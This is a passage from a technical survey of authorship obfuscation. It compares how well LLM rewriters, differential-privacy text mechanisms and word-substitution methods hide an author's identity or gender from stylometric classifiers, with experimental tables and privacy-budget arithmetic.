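| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 11% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 60% |

The last column shows the effect of a disguise that halves the evidence in each text. Bob then needs twenty texts instead of ten to reach the same probability, which takes him about ten weeks longer if Alice posts weekly.

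Real texts aren't independent. If Alice misspells the same word in ten posts, or writes about beekeeping in all of them, the repetition gives Bob little new information. The probability would therefore usually rise more slowly than in the table. The figure of 0.5 is also an average, and some texts will point to the wrong person.

Experiments show the same kind of growth. In Bao and Carpuat's collection of 68,000 Reddit users, LUAR ranked the right author in its top eight 2% of the time when given one unaltered comment and 93% of the time when given sixteen. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with rewritten posts. They divided the posts of each of their 250 users into two bundles, rewrote both, and had LUAR match one to the other. The table shows how often the right account was among the top eight. AAST is their own method, run here with the language model Phi-4.

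| Posts in each bundle | Original | Keep it Private | JAMDEC | AAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 63.6% | 27.2% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 86.4% | 41.6% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |

With sixteen posts, Keep it Private gave almost no protection, even though its training rewarded distance from the original in LUAR. That reward compares each rewrite only with its own original, so it does not push rewrites of the same person's posts apart. If the program shifts all of someone's posts in the same direction, the rewrites are far from the originals but still close to one another.

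RUPTA, a 2025 program that anonymises texts with a language model, did no better. With sixteen posts, the right account was in the top eight at least 98% of the time. RUPTA was designed to remove personal details, so this tested ordinary rewriting by a language model, which was not enough to hide the author here.

### Choosing the rewrites as a set

AAST chooses the rewrites for all of a user's posts together. It first summarises each post, then has a language model write four new versions from the summary. It discards the two that are closest to the original, and puts one of the remaining versions into the bundle for the time being. It then goes through the posts one by one and tries each version in its place, using LUAR to score the whole bundle:

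$$L = 0.6 \, s_{\text{partner}} - 0.4 \, s_{\text{crowd}}$$

A lower score is better. $s_{\text{partner}}$ is the version's similarity to the same user's other bundle, and $s_{\text{crowd}}$ is its average similarity to the eight nearest bundles by other people. A version with a good score resembles the user's other writing less and their neighbours' writing more. If several versions score almost equally well, the program picks the one that shares the fewest character sequences with the user's other bundle.

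Ma and colleagues also ran AAST without this selection step, using the same summaries and language model. Given sixteen posts, LUAR then ranked the right account in its top eight 75.1% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the full method and 100% for the original posts. Rewriting therefore accounts for more of the fall in attribution than selection does, although Ma and colleagues call selection the main source of the gain in privacy. Selection made more difference to verification, where the AUC was 89.7% for the original posts, 85.8% after rewriting alone and 66.7% with selection. Meaning and grammar scores were about the same with and without selection.

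The test with LUAR favours AAST because AAST itself uses LUAR to make its choices. A separate attribution model, which counted sequences of characters and words, gives a fairer comparison. Given sixteen posts, it ranked the right account in its top eight 79.2% of the time for the originals, 64.3% after Keep it Private, 39.8% after JAMDEC and 22.4% after AAST. AAST also took less computation than its rivals. It rewrote 8,000 blog entries in 5.8 hours, while JAMDEC needed about five days on the same three graphics processors.

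But the experiment assumes favorable conditions. AAST could change every post in both bundles, while someone who has been blogging for a year can disguise only new posts. Both bundles were also disguised, whereas Bob would compare Alice's disguised letter with her ordinary emails.

Ma and colleagues came closer to Bob's position by comparing rewritten tweets from 500 journalists with the same journalists' unaltered articles. The right journalist was among the top eight matches for 5.7% of the tweets rewritten with AAST, this time using the language model Mistral-Small, 8.1% with JAMDEC, and 14.7% with Keep it Private. Guessing would give 1.6%. They report no result for unaltered tweets, so it is hard to know how much of the protection came from rewriting and how much from the difference between tweets and articles.

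Moving a user's style towards the crowd's can also harm other people in the crowd, because an analyst may confuse the user with one of them. Ma and colleagues warn of this risk and advise extra care when the surrounding group is small, such as a company with a hundred employees.

### What stays in the text

Like round-trip translation, a faithful rewrite keeps content that can identify the writer. Li and colleagues tested this with a search program that compares posts by meaning and ignores style as far as possible. They limited the candidates to students in the author's style cluster. On Stack Exchange, rewriting reduced LUAR's risk ratio from 12.5 to 7.3, but the ratio for the search by meaning fell only from 14.9 to 14.2. After the rewriting, an analyst would have had more success looking for people who had asked about the same things.

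Personal details survive for the same reason. In the posts that Ma and colleagues examined, AAST kept a mother's Parkinson's diagnosis, a loss of faith and a tuition debt, because the posts were about these things. JAMDEC often lost such facts, which helps explain why it concealed authorship better than Keep it Private but scored poorly for meaning. A reader who knows the family can identify the writer from such details without stylometry. A frontier language model can use them too, though none of these experiments used one as the analyst.

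Rewriting usually preserves the order of the argument too, because A4NT works sentence by sentence and JAMDEC can do the same. The cluster method is designed to copy the structure. If a student always thanks the previous speaker, objects, and closes with two numbered questions, the rewritten post will probably do the same. The template even keeps the student's own hedges, filler words and punctuation.

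Language models also copy smaller marks, such as web addresses, user names, hashtags, numbers, emojis and repeated punctuation. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced these with neutral labels before AAST rewrote the posts with Mistral-Small. With sixteen posts per bundle, LUAR ranked the right account in its top eight 13.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% when the marks stayed in. The score for meaning fell from 72.6 to 50.6, since a post about debt makes less sense without its numbers. A person editing by hand could delete the emojis but keep the amounts.

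## Rewriting with a differential privacy guarantee

The rewriters described so far have been tested against particular analysts, and those results are little help in predicting how well they will work against future ones. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced for databases in 2006, instead puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from what is published. Several programs now rewrite text under such a limit, but those that produce readable text set it so high that it guarantees almost no privacy.

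### What the guarantee promises

Such a program has to make random choices. Survey researchers have used the same idea since 1965 in a technique called randomised response. Suppose an employer asks staff whether they have ever stolen from the till. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A thief then has a three in four chance of saying "yes" and an honest person has a one in four chance, so nobody can be sure that a person who says "yes" has stolen.

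For a text rewriter $M$, the requirement is that for any two input texts $x$ and $x'$, and any output $z$,

$$\Pr[M(x) = z] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(x') = z]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. In the survey, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. Researchers call this local differential privacy because writers apply it to their own texts before sharing them.

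If Bob again starts with odds of 1 to 99 on Alice, the rewritten letter can multiply them by $e^{\varepsilon}$ at most.

| $\varepsilon$ for the letter | Largest factor | Highest possible probability for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

This ceiling applies even to attribution software that nobody has written yet, and even if Bob knows exactly which program Alice used and trains on its output. Testing against a classifier can't give her such a ceiling. Bob can't raise it by processing the published letter, whereas he can undo a disguise made of look-alike characters by replacing them with the normal ones. The ceiling doesn't cover what Bob learns from other sources, such as his network logs.

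The guarantee severely limits how much of the original meaning a rewrite can keep, because it applies to any two texts, including Alice's letter and a stranger's essay about gardening. With a small $\varepsilon$, both must lead to every possible output with nearly the same probability, so the output can't convey much about unpaid overtime. The definition protects content as strictly as style, even though Alice wants to publish the content.

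### Adding noise to each word

The older mechanism replaces one word at a time. It adds random noise to the word's embedding, then picks a word whose embedding is close to the result. When the noise is small, it often picks the original word again.

Under the strict definition, "overtime" and "tulip" would need almost the same chance of turning into any given word. Most word-level methods therefore use a weaker notion, metric differential privacy, which *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) calls predominant for this purpose. It replaces $e^{\varepsilon}$ with $e^{\varepsilon d(x,x')}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. This makes similar words hard to tell apart but may leave very different words easy to distinguish. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 here therefore doesn't mean the same as the $\varepsilon$ of 10 in the table above.

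In *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) raise several objections to word-level methods. The output always has as many words as the input, so a 300-word output can't have come from a 200-word text, and the guarantee applies only between texts of equal length. These methods also preserve word order and sentence length. If Alice writes long sentences full of subordinate clauses, her disguised text will have them too, and other researchers have identified authors from sentence structure alone.

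The rewritten text is less grammatical because the program ignores neighbouring words. In a test on 1,000 words, 17.3% changed word class (from noun to adjective, for example) at an $\varepsilon$ of 8, and 7.8% still did at an $\varepsilon$ of 10.

In the metric version, a greater distance between two texts can also weaken the guarantee without changing $\varepsilon$. "Today I feel great" and "I feel great today" differ only in where the writer puts "today". If both sentences also mention getting a coffee, with "today" still first in one and last in the other, the difference in style is the same, but the distance grows because more words have shifted by one place.

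Mattern and colleagues then tested word noise on film reviews by ten IMDb users. One analyst trained on the original reviews, and another on reviews that had been through the same program. The author and sentiment scores run from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so bad grammar raises it. The last column shows results for their own alternative, a paraphrasing program.

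| | Original | Noise, $\varepsilon$ = 6 | Noise, $\varepsilon$ = 8 | Noise, $\varepsilon$ = 10 | Paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, analyst trained on originals | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.19–0.22 |
| Author, analyst trained on disguised texts | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Sentiment, trained on disguised texts | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Perplexity | 44.5 | 5,003 | 3,544 | 1,414 | 34–37 |

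With an $\varepsilon$ of 10, word noise hides almost nothing from an analyst who has trained on disguised reviews, although it looks like a good disguise against one who hasn't. With an $\varepsilon$ of 6, it hides the author slightly better than the paraphraser does, but it destroys most of the sentiment and nearly all of the grammar.

### Paraphrasing at a set temperature

A paraphraser can change the length and structure of a text, which answers the first objections. Mattern and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to paraphrase. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduced DP-Prompt, which prompts an existing model to paraphrase the document, with no additional training.

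Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a score $u_j$ for every token in its vocabulary. DP-Prompt clips the scores, which means that it raises any score below a lower limit $b_1$ to $b_1$ and cuts any score above an upper limit $b_2$ to $b_2$. It then picks the next token at random with probabilities

$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal and the text more random.

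The guarantee follows from the clipping. If Alice had written a different letter, the score of any token could differ by at most $b_2 - b_1$. The top of the fraction could therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{(b_2-b_1)/T}$, and so could the bottom. Together they change the probability of a token by at most $e^{2(b_2-b_1)/T}$. These factors multiply from token to token, so for a paraphrase of $n$ tokens

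$$\varepsilon = \frac{2n(b_2 - b_1)}{T}$$

The proof requires the program to choose from the whole vocabulary. Many systems choose only from the 40 highest-scoring tokens, which improves the text but voids the guarantee, because a token may have zero probability when the program rewrites one letter but not when it rewrites another.

### Epsilon for a text of 100 tokens

Suppose the clipped scores span a range of 10 and the temperature is 1, the setting at which Li and colleagues ran DP-Prompt on student posts (without clipping). For 100 tokens,

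$$\varepsilon = \frac{2 \times 100 \times 10}{1} = 2000$$

The factor $e^{2000}$ has 869 digits. Even an $\varepsilon$ of about 23 would let an analyst pick one person out of the world's eight billion with better than even odds. So the formal guarantee still allows Bob to be certain that Alice wrote the letter.

To bring $\varepsilon$ down to 1, Alice would need a temperature of 2,000. The highest-scoring token would then be at most $e^{10/2000}$, or 1.005, times as probable as the lowest-scoring one, so her letter would be a string of random tokens.

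A narrower clipping range doesn't help, because only the ratio of the range to the temperature matters. The guarantee limits how strongly the model can favor one token over another, but fluent writing requires strong preferences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly that of GPT-2, the best token must be about 50,000 times as probable as each of the others to have even a 50% chance when they all score the minimum. This requires a range-to-temperature ratio of 10.8, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 21.6 per token and more than 2,100 for the text.

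The same arithmetic casts doubt on the small values that Mattern and colleagues list for their paraphraser. They describe scores held between 0 and 1 and temperatures as high as 20. At a temperature of 20, no token could be more than 1.05 times as probable as another, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the text was as fluent as the original reviews.

### Measured protection

Paraphrasing can protect authors well in tests even when the formal bound is useless. Utpala and colleagues had the open model Flan-T5 paraphrase film reviews by ten people, using clipped scores and a temperature of 1. A classifier trained on such paraphrases to name the author scored an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.93 on the original reviews and about 0.10 for guessing. A sentiment classifier scored 0.66 on the paraphrases. At a temperature of 1.5, the author score fell to 0.13, but the sentiment score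 fell to 0.52, close to chance.

The bound is so much worse than the measurement because it assumes every token reveals as much as it could, and real paraphrases reveal far less. But if Alice relies on the measurement, she is trusting a test against today's classifiers, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

Utpala and colleagues got their headline results from GPT-3.5, which fully preserved sentiment at a temperature of 1.5. Against their stronger analyst, which worked from the text itself and had trained on paraphrases, the author score for film reviews fell only from 0.99 to about 0.89. These runs used no clipping because OpenAI didn't reveal the model's scores. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can only store numbers up to a certain size. That is true, but in the 16-bit format they used for the open models, that limit would allow an $\varepsilon$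 of about 17 million for 100 tokens. They also concede that sending private documents to OpenAI defeats the purpose of a local guarantee.

### Later rewriters

In *DP-MLM*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024) returned to replacing one token at a time but used the context to choose each replacement. Their program hides a token, gives a language model both the original sentence and the one with the gap, and fills the gap by the same clipping and sampling. They compared it with DP-Prompt and a reconstruction of the GPT-2 paraphraser on Yelp reviews by ten authors. The analyst had trained on rewritten reviews and scored 0.87 on the originals. Similarity in meaning is 1 for identical texts.

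| Rewriter | Author score at $\varepsilon$ = 10 per token | at 50 | at 250 | Similarity in meaning at 10 | at 50 | at 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MLM | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| DP-Prompt | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 paraphraser | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

At an epsilon of 10 per token, DP-MLM's reviews had lost nearly all their meaning but could still be traced to their authors most of the time. One likely reason is that the program replaces content words but skips stopwords, a standard list of common words that includes most function words. Analysts count function words first when identifying an author.

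The sample rewrites are worrying for anyone making an accusation, because a rewrite can change the facts. Given "Emma and Harriet were attacked yesterday", DP-MLM produced "Jim and Harriet were stabbed by" at a privacy budget (ε) of 100 per token. DP-Prompt returned the sentence unchanged at budgets of 50 and above, and produced unrelated words and fragments at 10.

The same nominal $\varepsilon$ can therefore mean very different things. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, measured this for six rewriters. They gave a program one of two texts, had an analyst guess from the output which it was, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the analyst is right with probability $p$, the measured privacy loss is

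$$\varepsilon_{\text{measured}} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

They use a cautious lower estimate of $p$. Being right 75% of the time gives an estimated $\varepsilon$ of 1.1, as in the survey, and a perfect record gives 7.5, the most that 10,000 trials can show. Two programs that add noise to a representation of the whole sentence stayed near zero even at a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1,000, mostly because their output was unrelated to the input. DP-Prompt and DP-MLM scored much higher because their nominal $\varepsilon$ is per token.

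Changing $\varepsilon$ had hardly any effect on the GPT-2 paraphraser. It had been trained on short descriptive sentences and tended to produce similar ones whatever the input. For example, it turned a request to play some music into "The people are rainbow colored". This probably explains why its author scores stayed steady on the Yelp reviews. It protected the reviewers, but only by producing text that had little to do with what they wrote.

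This audit is useful for comparing programs, but it can't replace a guarantee, because a better analyst might guess right more often. It also mostly used pairs of texts with dissimilar content, so a rewriter that kept the subject and hid the style perfectly would do badly on it.

*Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) introduces DP-ST, a program designed to use less of the privacy budget. DP-ST reduces a document to statements with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Mark Zuckerberg, founded, Facebook". It replaces each statement with one chosen at random from a group of similar ones in a public collection of about 13 million, favouring close matches. A language model then writes a new text from the replacements. This step does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only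 already protected statements, and it discards the author's grammar, word order and sentence length.

Meisenbacher and colleagues report more coherent text at low budgets than earlier methods produced. Their budgets still total 10 to 100 for a 100-word document, and even 10 would let Bob reach 99.6%. The guarantee is also weaker than the strict one, since it hides which statement in a group the author made but not which group it came from. The rewriting also distorts the content. In the 2026 audit, DP-ST turned a customer's remark that a heating-oil company had their name and email address on file into "We have bottles on record."

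In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) measured 67 grammatical features in 9,691 web documents before and after rewriting with DP-MLM and the GPT-2 paraphraser. Both removed personal pronouns, direct questions and references to time and place, and the paraphraser also made persuasive writing markedly more neutral. Alice's complaint about what happened to her in the office last week would read more like an impersonal report. Making writers sound alike might make them harder to identify, but Arnold did not test attribution.

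### Guarantees per word, per document and per author

Privacy losses add up, so an $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing how much text it covers. The table shows what different per-token guarantees amount to for someone who publishes fifty posts of 100 tokens each.

| $\varepsilon$ per token | $\varepsilon$ per post | $\varepsilon$ for all fifty posts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
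| 0.01 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 1 |

A per-token guarantee is almost meaningless to a writer until they multiply its $\varepsilon$ by the number of tokens in the text. If Alice publishes a single letter and never writes under that name again, she needs a guarantee for the document. A blogger needs one for the author, covering everything published under the pseudonym, because an analyst can combine the posts. If each post has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the upper limit on Bob's confidence rises from 2.7% after one post to 60% after five and 99.6% after ten.

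None of these rewriters guarantees privacy per author at a privacy level that leaves the text readable. AAST works at the author level, since it chooses a user's posts as a set, and Ma and colleagues attach a formal privacy statement to it. But that statement covers one noisy selection step early in the process, not the posts the user publishes.

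## Hiding gender and other traits from classifiers

An advertiser may profile customers only to learn whether they are men or women, and the guess can affect those customers. Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, cite a study in which Google showed fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs to users it had profiled as female. They also mention women who try to pass as men on online forums. If Bob could work out that a woman under thirty wrote the letter, he might narrow his suspects from a hundred to a dozen.

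### What a gender classifier learns

Linguists had long studied differences between men's and women's speech, but some expected to find none in formal writing. Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002), in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, showed that a program could correctly infer an author's gender from formal writing about 80% of the time. They used 566 documents, averaging 34,320 words, from the British National Corpus, a collection of modern British English. Their sample had equal numbers of documents by women and men in each genre.

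The classifier uses each document's rates of 405 function words and of 676 parts of speech and short sequences of them, such as a preposition followed by an article and a noun. It multiplies each rate by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, it labels the author female. To find the weights, the program went through the training documents repeatedly. Whenever it misclassified one, it adjusted the weights, most of all for the features prominent in that document.

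The table gives average rates per 10,000 words.

| | Fiction, men | Fiction, women | Non-fiction, men | Non-fiction, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 732 | 809 | 291 | 331 |
| "she" | 67 | 139 | 9 | 22 |
| "a", "an", "the", "no" | 735 | 626 | 884 | 822 |
| "the" | 520 | 418 | 611 | 614 |
| "for" | 56 | 61 | 78 | 91 |
| "and" | 234 | 249 | 242 | 287 |

Individual writers differ widely around these averages. The standard errors that Koppel and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 167 for pronouns in fiction by authors of the same gender, more than twice the gap of 77 between the men's average and the women's. If the rates follow a bell curve, a classifier that uses a single feature is right with probability

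$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad d = \frac{\text{gap between the averages}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For pronouns, $d$ is 0.46 and the accuracy is only 59%. "The" does better, with a $d$ of 1.10 and an accuracy of 71%. The full classifier reaches about 80% by adding up many weak clues, and it doesn't need all 1,081 of them. With eight features pointing each way, it was still right for 79.1% of the non-fiction and 76.8% of the fiction.

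Even function words partly reflect subject matter. The women's fiction has twice as many uses of "she" as the men's, probably because women write more about female characters. A novelist could hardly hide that difference without changing the characters.

### Why accuracy falls on other kinds of writing

When Koppel and colleagues trained the classifier on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, or the reverse, it did barely better than guessing. Pronoun rates may explain this. A classifier trained on non-fiction might set its boundary at a pronoun rate of 311, halfway between the men's average and the women's. But men's fiction averages 732, so this classifier would label nearly every novelist female and be right half the time. Genre affects style much more than gender does, and the same method told fiction from non-fiction with 98% accuracy.

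On social media, the useful features are different again. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, trained a classifier on the 10,000 most common words and symbols in tweets by 14,464 Americans. It correctly identified the gender of 88.0% of them, using an average of 637 tweets per person. Pronouns, emoticons, exclamation marks and "omg" indicated women, while "bro" and strong swear words tended to indicate men. Articles made no significant difference, although they are very useful for classifying British fiction.

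Many of the words that best predict gender on Twitter concern the writer's life more than their style. "Husband" pointed to women and "wife" to men because of whom people tend to marry. A classifier that relies on such words does well on personal posts but has few of them to use in a product manual.

Some supposed markers of gender don't carry over even between informal settings. An earlier study found that women on Twitter used more ellipses, but Lawson and Murray, in *Identifying User Demographic Traits through Virtual-World Language Use*, found no such difference in online game chat. They did find that women used more emoticons. After they adjusted for how much each group wrote, about 61% of emoticons came from women. A single emoticon is therefore about 1.6 times as likely to come from a woman as from a man, which is weak evidence on its own.

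The gender labels are approximate. Bamman and colleagues assigned each user the gender most common for their first name in American records, without knowing how users described themselves. The earlier Twitter study identified men and women by their links to fraternities, sororities and hygiene products. A classifier trained on users chosen this way learns how the most conspicuously gendered users write and may do worse on everyone else.

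Age classifiers work the same way. Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh, in *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks*, used Dutch posts averaging only 12.2 words and symbols from the Belgian site Netlog. From single posts, their classifier distinguished users under 16 from those 16 and over with 71.3% accuracy, and from those 25 and over with 88.2% accuracy. They had to take the ages from user profiles without checking them, so an adult who posed as a teenager would have been counted as a teenager.

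### Replacing words associated with one gender

A writer who knows which words a classifier associates with women can swap them for others. Reddy and Knight built a program that automates this. They assumed that the writer has similar texts to learn from and knows that the analyst's classifier counts words, but cannot query it. They collected writing by 945,951 Twitter users and 432,983 Yelp reviewers, and inferred gender from first names. They trained the analyst's classifier on 45% of the people, trained the disguise on a different 45%, and tested on the rest.

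The program first measures how strongly each word $f$ points to a gender $y$:

$$\text{nPMI}(f,y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(f,y)}{P(f)\,P(y)}}{-\log P(f,y)}$$

The numerator is zero if men and women use the word equally often, and the denominator keeps rare words from getting extreme scores. A word's association with one gender is its score for that gender minus its score for the other. Suppose one word in 1,000 is "yummy" and women write 80% of its uses. Its score is 0.066 for women and −0.108 for men, so its association with men is −0.17.

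If the writer wants to pass as a man, the program tries to replace every word with a negative association. A replacement must be similar enough to the original and more associated with men, so a neutral word such as "tasty" would qualify. The program then picks the qualifying word that best fits the original word and the two words on either side.

Reddy and Knight measured similarity with word embeddings that take grammatical relations into account. Ordinary embeddings gave "eat" and "stomachs" as the nearest neighbours of "eating", neither of which can replace it in a sentence. The grammar-aware embeddings gave "devouring" and "consuming". The writer sets how similar a replacement must be, and a lower threshold allows more changes.

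| Similarity threshold | Twitter: words changed | Twitter: accuracy | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 0% | 69.7% | 0% | 74.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 62.1% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 48.4% | 4.6% | 34.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 8.1% |

Accuracy here is how often the classifier identified a writer's true gender when all the writers tried to pass as the other gender. One Yelp figure looks anomalous, because changing six words in a thousand lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points, while changing nearly eight times as many lowered it by only four more.

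At a threshold of 0.8, some of the changes are harmless, such as "Took my friend here" becoming "Took my buddy here". Others change the facts, as when "I like burgers a lot" became "I like paninis a lot" and "people from Lafayette on twitter" became "people from Plano on tumblr". Reddy and Knight judged a few examples themselves and thought most substitutions left the meaning largely intact, but they had no independent readers check this judgment.

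They also made the Yelp test easier by removing reviews of businesses where more than 80% of the reviewers were of one gender. Such reviews are full of words like "pedicure" and "barber", and they thought it futile to disguise these words without changing the message. Someone who mostly reviews nail salons would therefore get less protection than the table shows.

### Why the target is 50%

On Yelp, the lowest threshold reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8.1%, which looks like the best result in the table. But, as with A4NT, an analyst who knows that these reviewers used the program can reverse every answer, and will then be right 91.9% of the time. That is far better than the 74.7% the classifier managed before anyone used a disguise. In general, if a disguise drives accuracy on a two-way trait to 10%, an analyst who knows about it reverses the answers and is right 90% of the time. With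 equal numbers of men and women, and a classifier whose accuracy is $a$, this analyst gets

$$\max(a,\; 1-a)$$

which is lowest when $a$ is 50%. Reddy and Knight's program came closest to this on Twitter at a threshold of 0.8, where reversing the answers gives only 51.6%. They mention 50% as the aim for a user who wants the classifier to be uncertain, but they designed their program to reach a chosen label.

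Reversing a classifier's output helps little when there are many possible answers. If Bob has 100 suspects and learns that his classifier is always wrong, he can rule out the person it names, but 99 remain. Low accuracy is therefore a reasonable goal for a writer hiding among many candidates, but not for one hiding from a gender classifier, whose answer Bob could reverse.

The analyst does need to know who used the disguise. At the lowest threshold, more than about 37% of the Yelp reviewers would have to use it before overall accuracy fell below 50%. With fewer users, the analyst would do better to leave the classifier's answers alone than to reverse them. A woman who is one of the few people using such a program may therefore pass as a man quite safely until the program becomes popular or the analyst learns to recognise its output.

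Choosing at random which gender to imitate would avoid this problem. Reddy and Knight also had the program exaggerate each writer's true gender, which raised the classifier's accuracy to 96.9% on Yelp and 88.7% on Twitter at the lowest threshold. If the program tossed a coin for each writer to decide whether to push the text towards men or women, average accuracy would be 52.5% on Yelp and 55.5% on Twitter. Reversing the answers would then not help an analyst, even one who knew exactly how the program worked. The substitutions would still make the text worse.

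Fifty per cent accuracy is the right target only when the two groups are the same size. If 80% of a site's users are women, anyone who always answers "woman" is right 80% of the time, however well the writers disguise their text. A disguise succeeds if the analyst is no more certain of a writer's gender after reading the text than before.

### Combining paraphrases

*Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) introduced ParChoice, which changes grammatical constructions as well as single words. It can turn "John saw Mary" into "Mary was seen by John", or "John didn't see Mary" into "I don't think John saw Mary". It then applies simple rules, such as expanding contractions or dropping commas, and replaces words and phrases using two paraphrase databases. Finally, it can add spelling mistakes typical of the target group.

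ParChoice combines these changes to produce many versions of each sentence. A classifier on the writer's side estimates how likely each version is to come from the target group and how likely it is to come from the writer's own group. ParChoice picks the version for which the first estimate exceeds the second by the most. To limit damage to the text, it allows an edit distance of no more than 10 from the original.

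Two of these steps need extra processing to produce correct English. The larger paraphrase database lists "I regret" as a substitute for "I am sorry", but only when a full sentence follows, so ParChoice checks the grammar of the next phrase before substituting it. WordNet, the other database, lists only basic forms such as "see", so ParChoice has to change them to "saw" or "seen" where the grammar requires it.

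Gröndahl and Asokan tested ParChoice on 10,000 sentences from Yelp reviews against three kinds of classifier. Two were neural networks that read the words in order, and the third used Writeprints features. The table shows how often each identified the writer's gender correctly.

| Analyst's classifier | Original | Paraphrases picked at random | Picked with a different classifier | Picked with the same kind of classifier |
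|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 83% | 71% | 47% | 39% |
| Convolutional network | 82% | 70% | 46% | 33% |
| Writeprints features | 75% | 67% | 60% | 27% |

The fourth column shows the most realistic case, because the writer used a simple word-counting classifier trained on other reviews. Disguising text with this classifier brought the two neural networks' accuracy close to 50%. It worked less well against Writeprints features, probably because counting only words captures little about punctuation or letter frequencies.

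The last column shows that knowing more about the analyst can backfire. ParChoice lowered the Writeprints classifier's accuracy to 27% when it used that classifier to guide its choices. An analyst who reversed the classifier's answers would be right 73% of the time, almost as often as on the original reviews. The weaker disguise, which lowered accuracy only to 60%, gives the analyst less information.

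Twenty people each compared 20 original sentences with rewrites by four programs, excluding unchanged rewrites, and rated how well the meaning was kept on a scale from 0 to 5. ParChoice did best, with an average of 2.7, but only 41% of its sentences scored at least 4. One common mistake was choosing the wrong sense of a word, such as replacing "man" with "mankind". A4NT, the network trained to mislead a classifier, averaged 1.7, and the other two neural programs scored below 1.

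A writer can correct such mistakes by hand, but this weakens the disguise somewhat. Gröndahl and Asokan proofread 100 of the Yelp sentences, restoring the original wording where ParChoice had changed the meaning. After these corrections, the rewriting still lowered the recurrent network's accuracy by 31 percentage points, but the Writeprints classifier's by only 10.

An analyst with a copy of ParChoice can go further than reversing the classifier's answers and retrain it on rewritten sentences. Gröndahl and Asokan tried this on the task of telling two bloggers apart, rather than two genders. Retraining raised the share of rewritten sentences that a recurrent network recognised from 36% to 88% for one blogger and from 52% to 92% for the other. It failed only when ParChoice had picked its paraphrases at random. Random choice gave the weakest protection against an ordinary analyst, so the writer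 has to decide which kind of analyst is more likely.

### Substitutions against an unseen classifier

Outside an experiment, a writer has neither the analyst's classifier nor the texts it was trained on. In *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021), Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała used three Twitter collections to test whether word substitutions still work under those conditions. They trained a substitute classifier on one collection, used it to choose the substitutions, and tested the results on a gender classifier trained on different tweets.

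The program removes each word in turn to measure how much the substitute classifier depends on it. It then replaces words, starting with those the classifier depends on most. The replacements come from a language model, which, unlike a list of synonyms, uses context to find words that fit the sentence.

The substitutions transferred well to an unseen classifier, and the most successful ones lowered its accuracy to below chance. Those came from a collection with weak labels, which the researchers had gathered automatically without checking each user's gender by hand. This is encouraging for a writer because it suggests that easily gathered, imperfect data are enough, and that gender classifiers rely on many of the same words. Authorship classifiers differ more, which is why Mutant-X's edits rarely worked on a second one.

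Emmery and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier's accuracy falls below chance, someone could do better than chance by reversing its predictions. They also tested whether people could spot the changes, and found that the more successful substitutions were less noticeable, though not invisible. In PAN's terms, that test measures only whether a text is sensible. It does not measure whether the text is still sound, because a tweet can read naturally even after a program has changed its meaning by replacing one town with another.

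### Stereotypes

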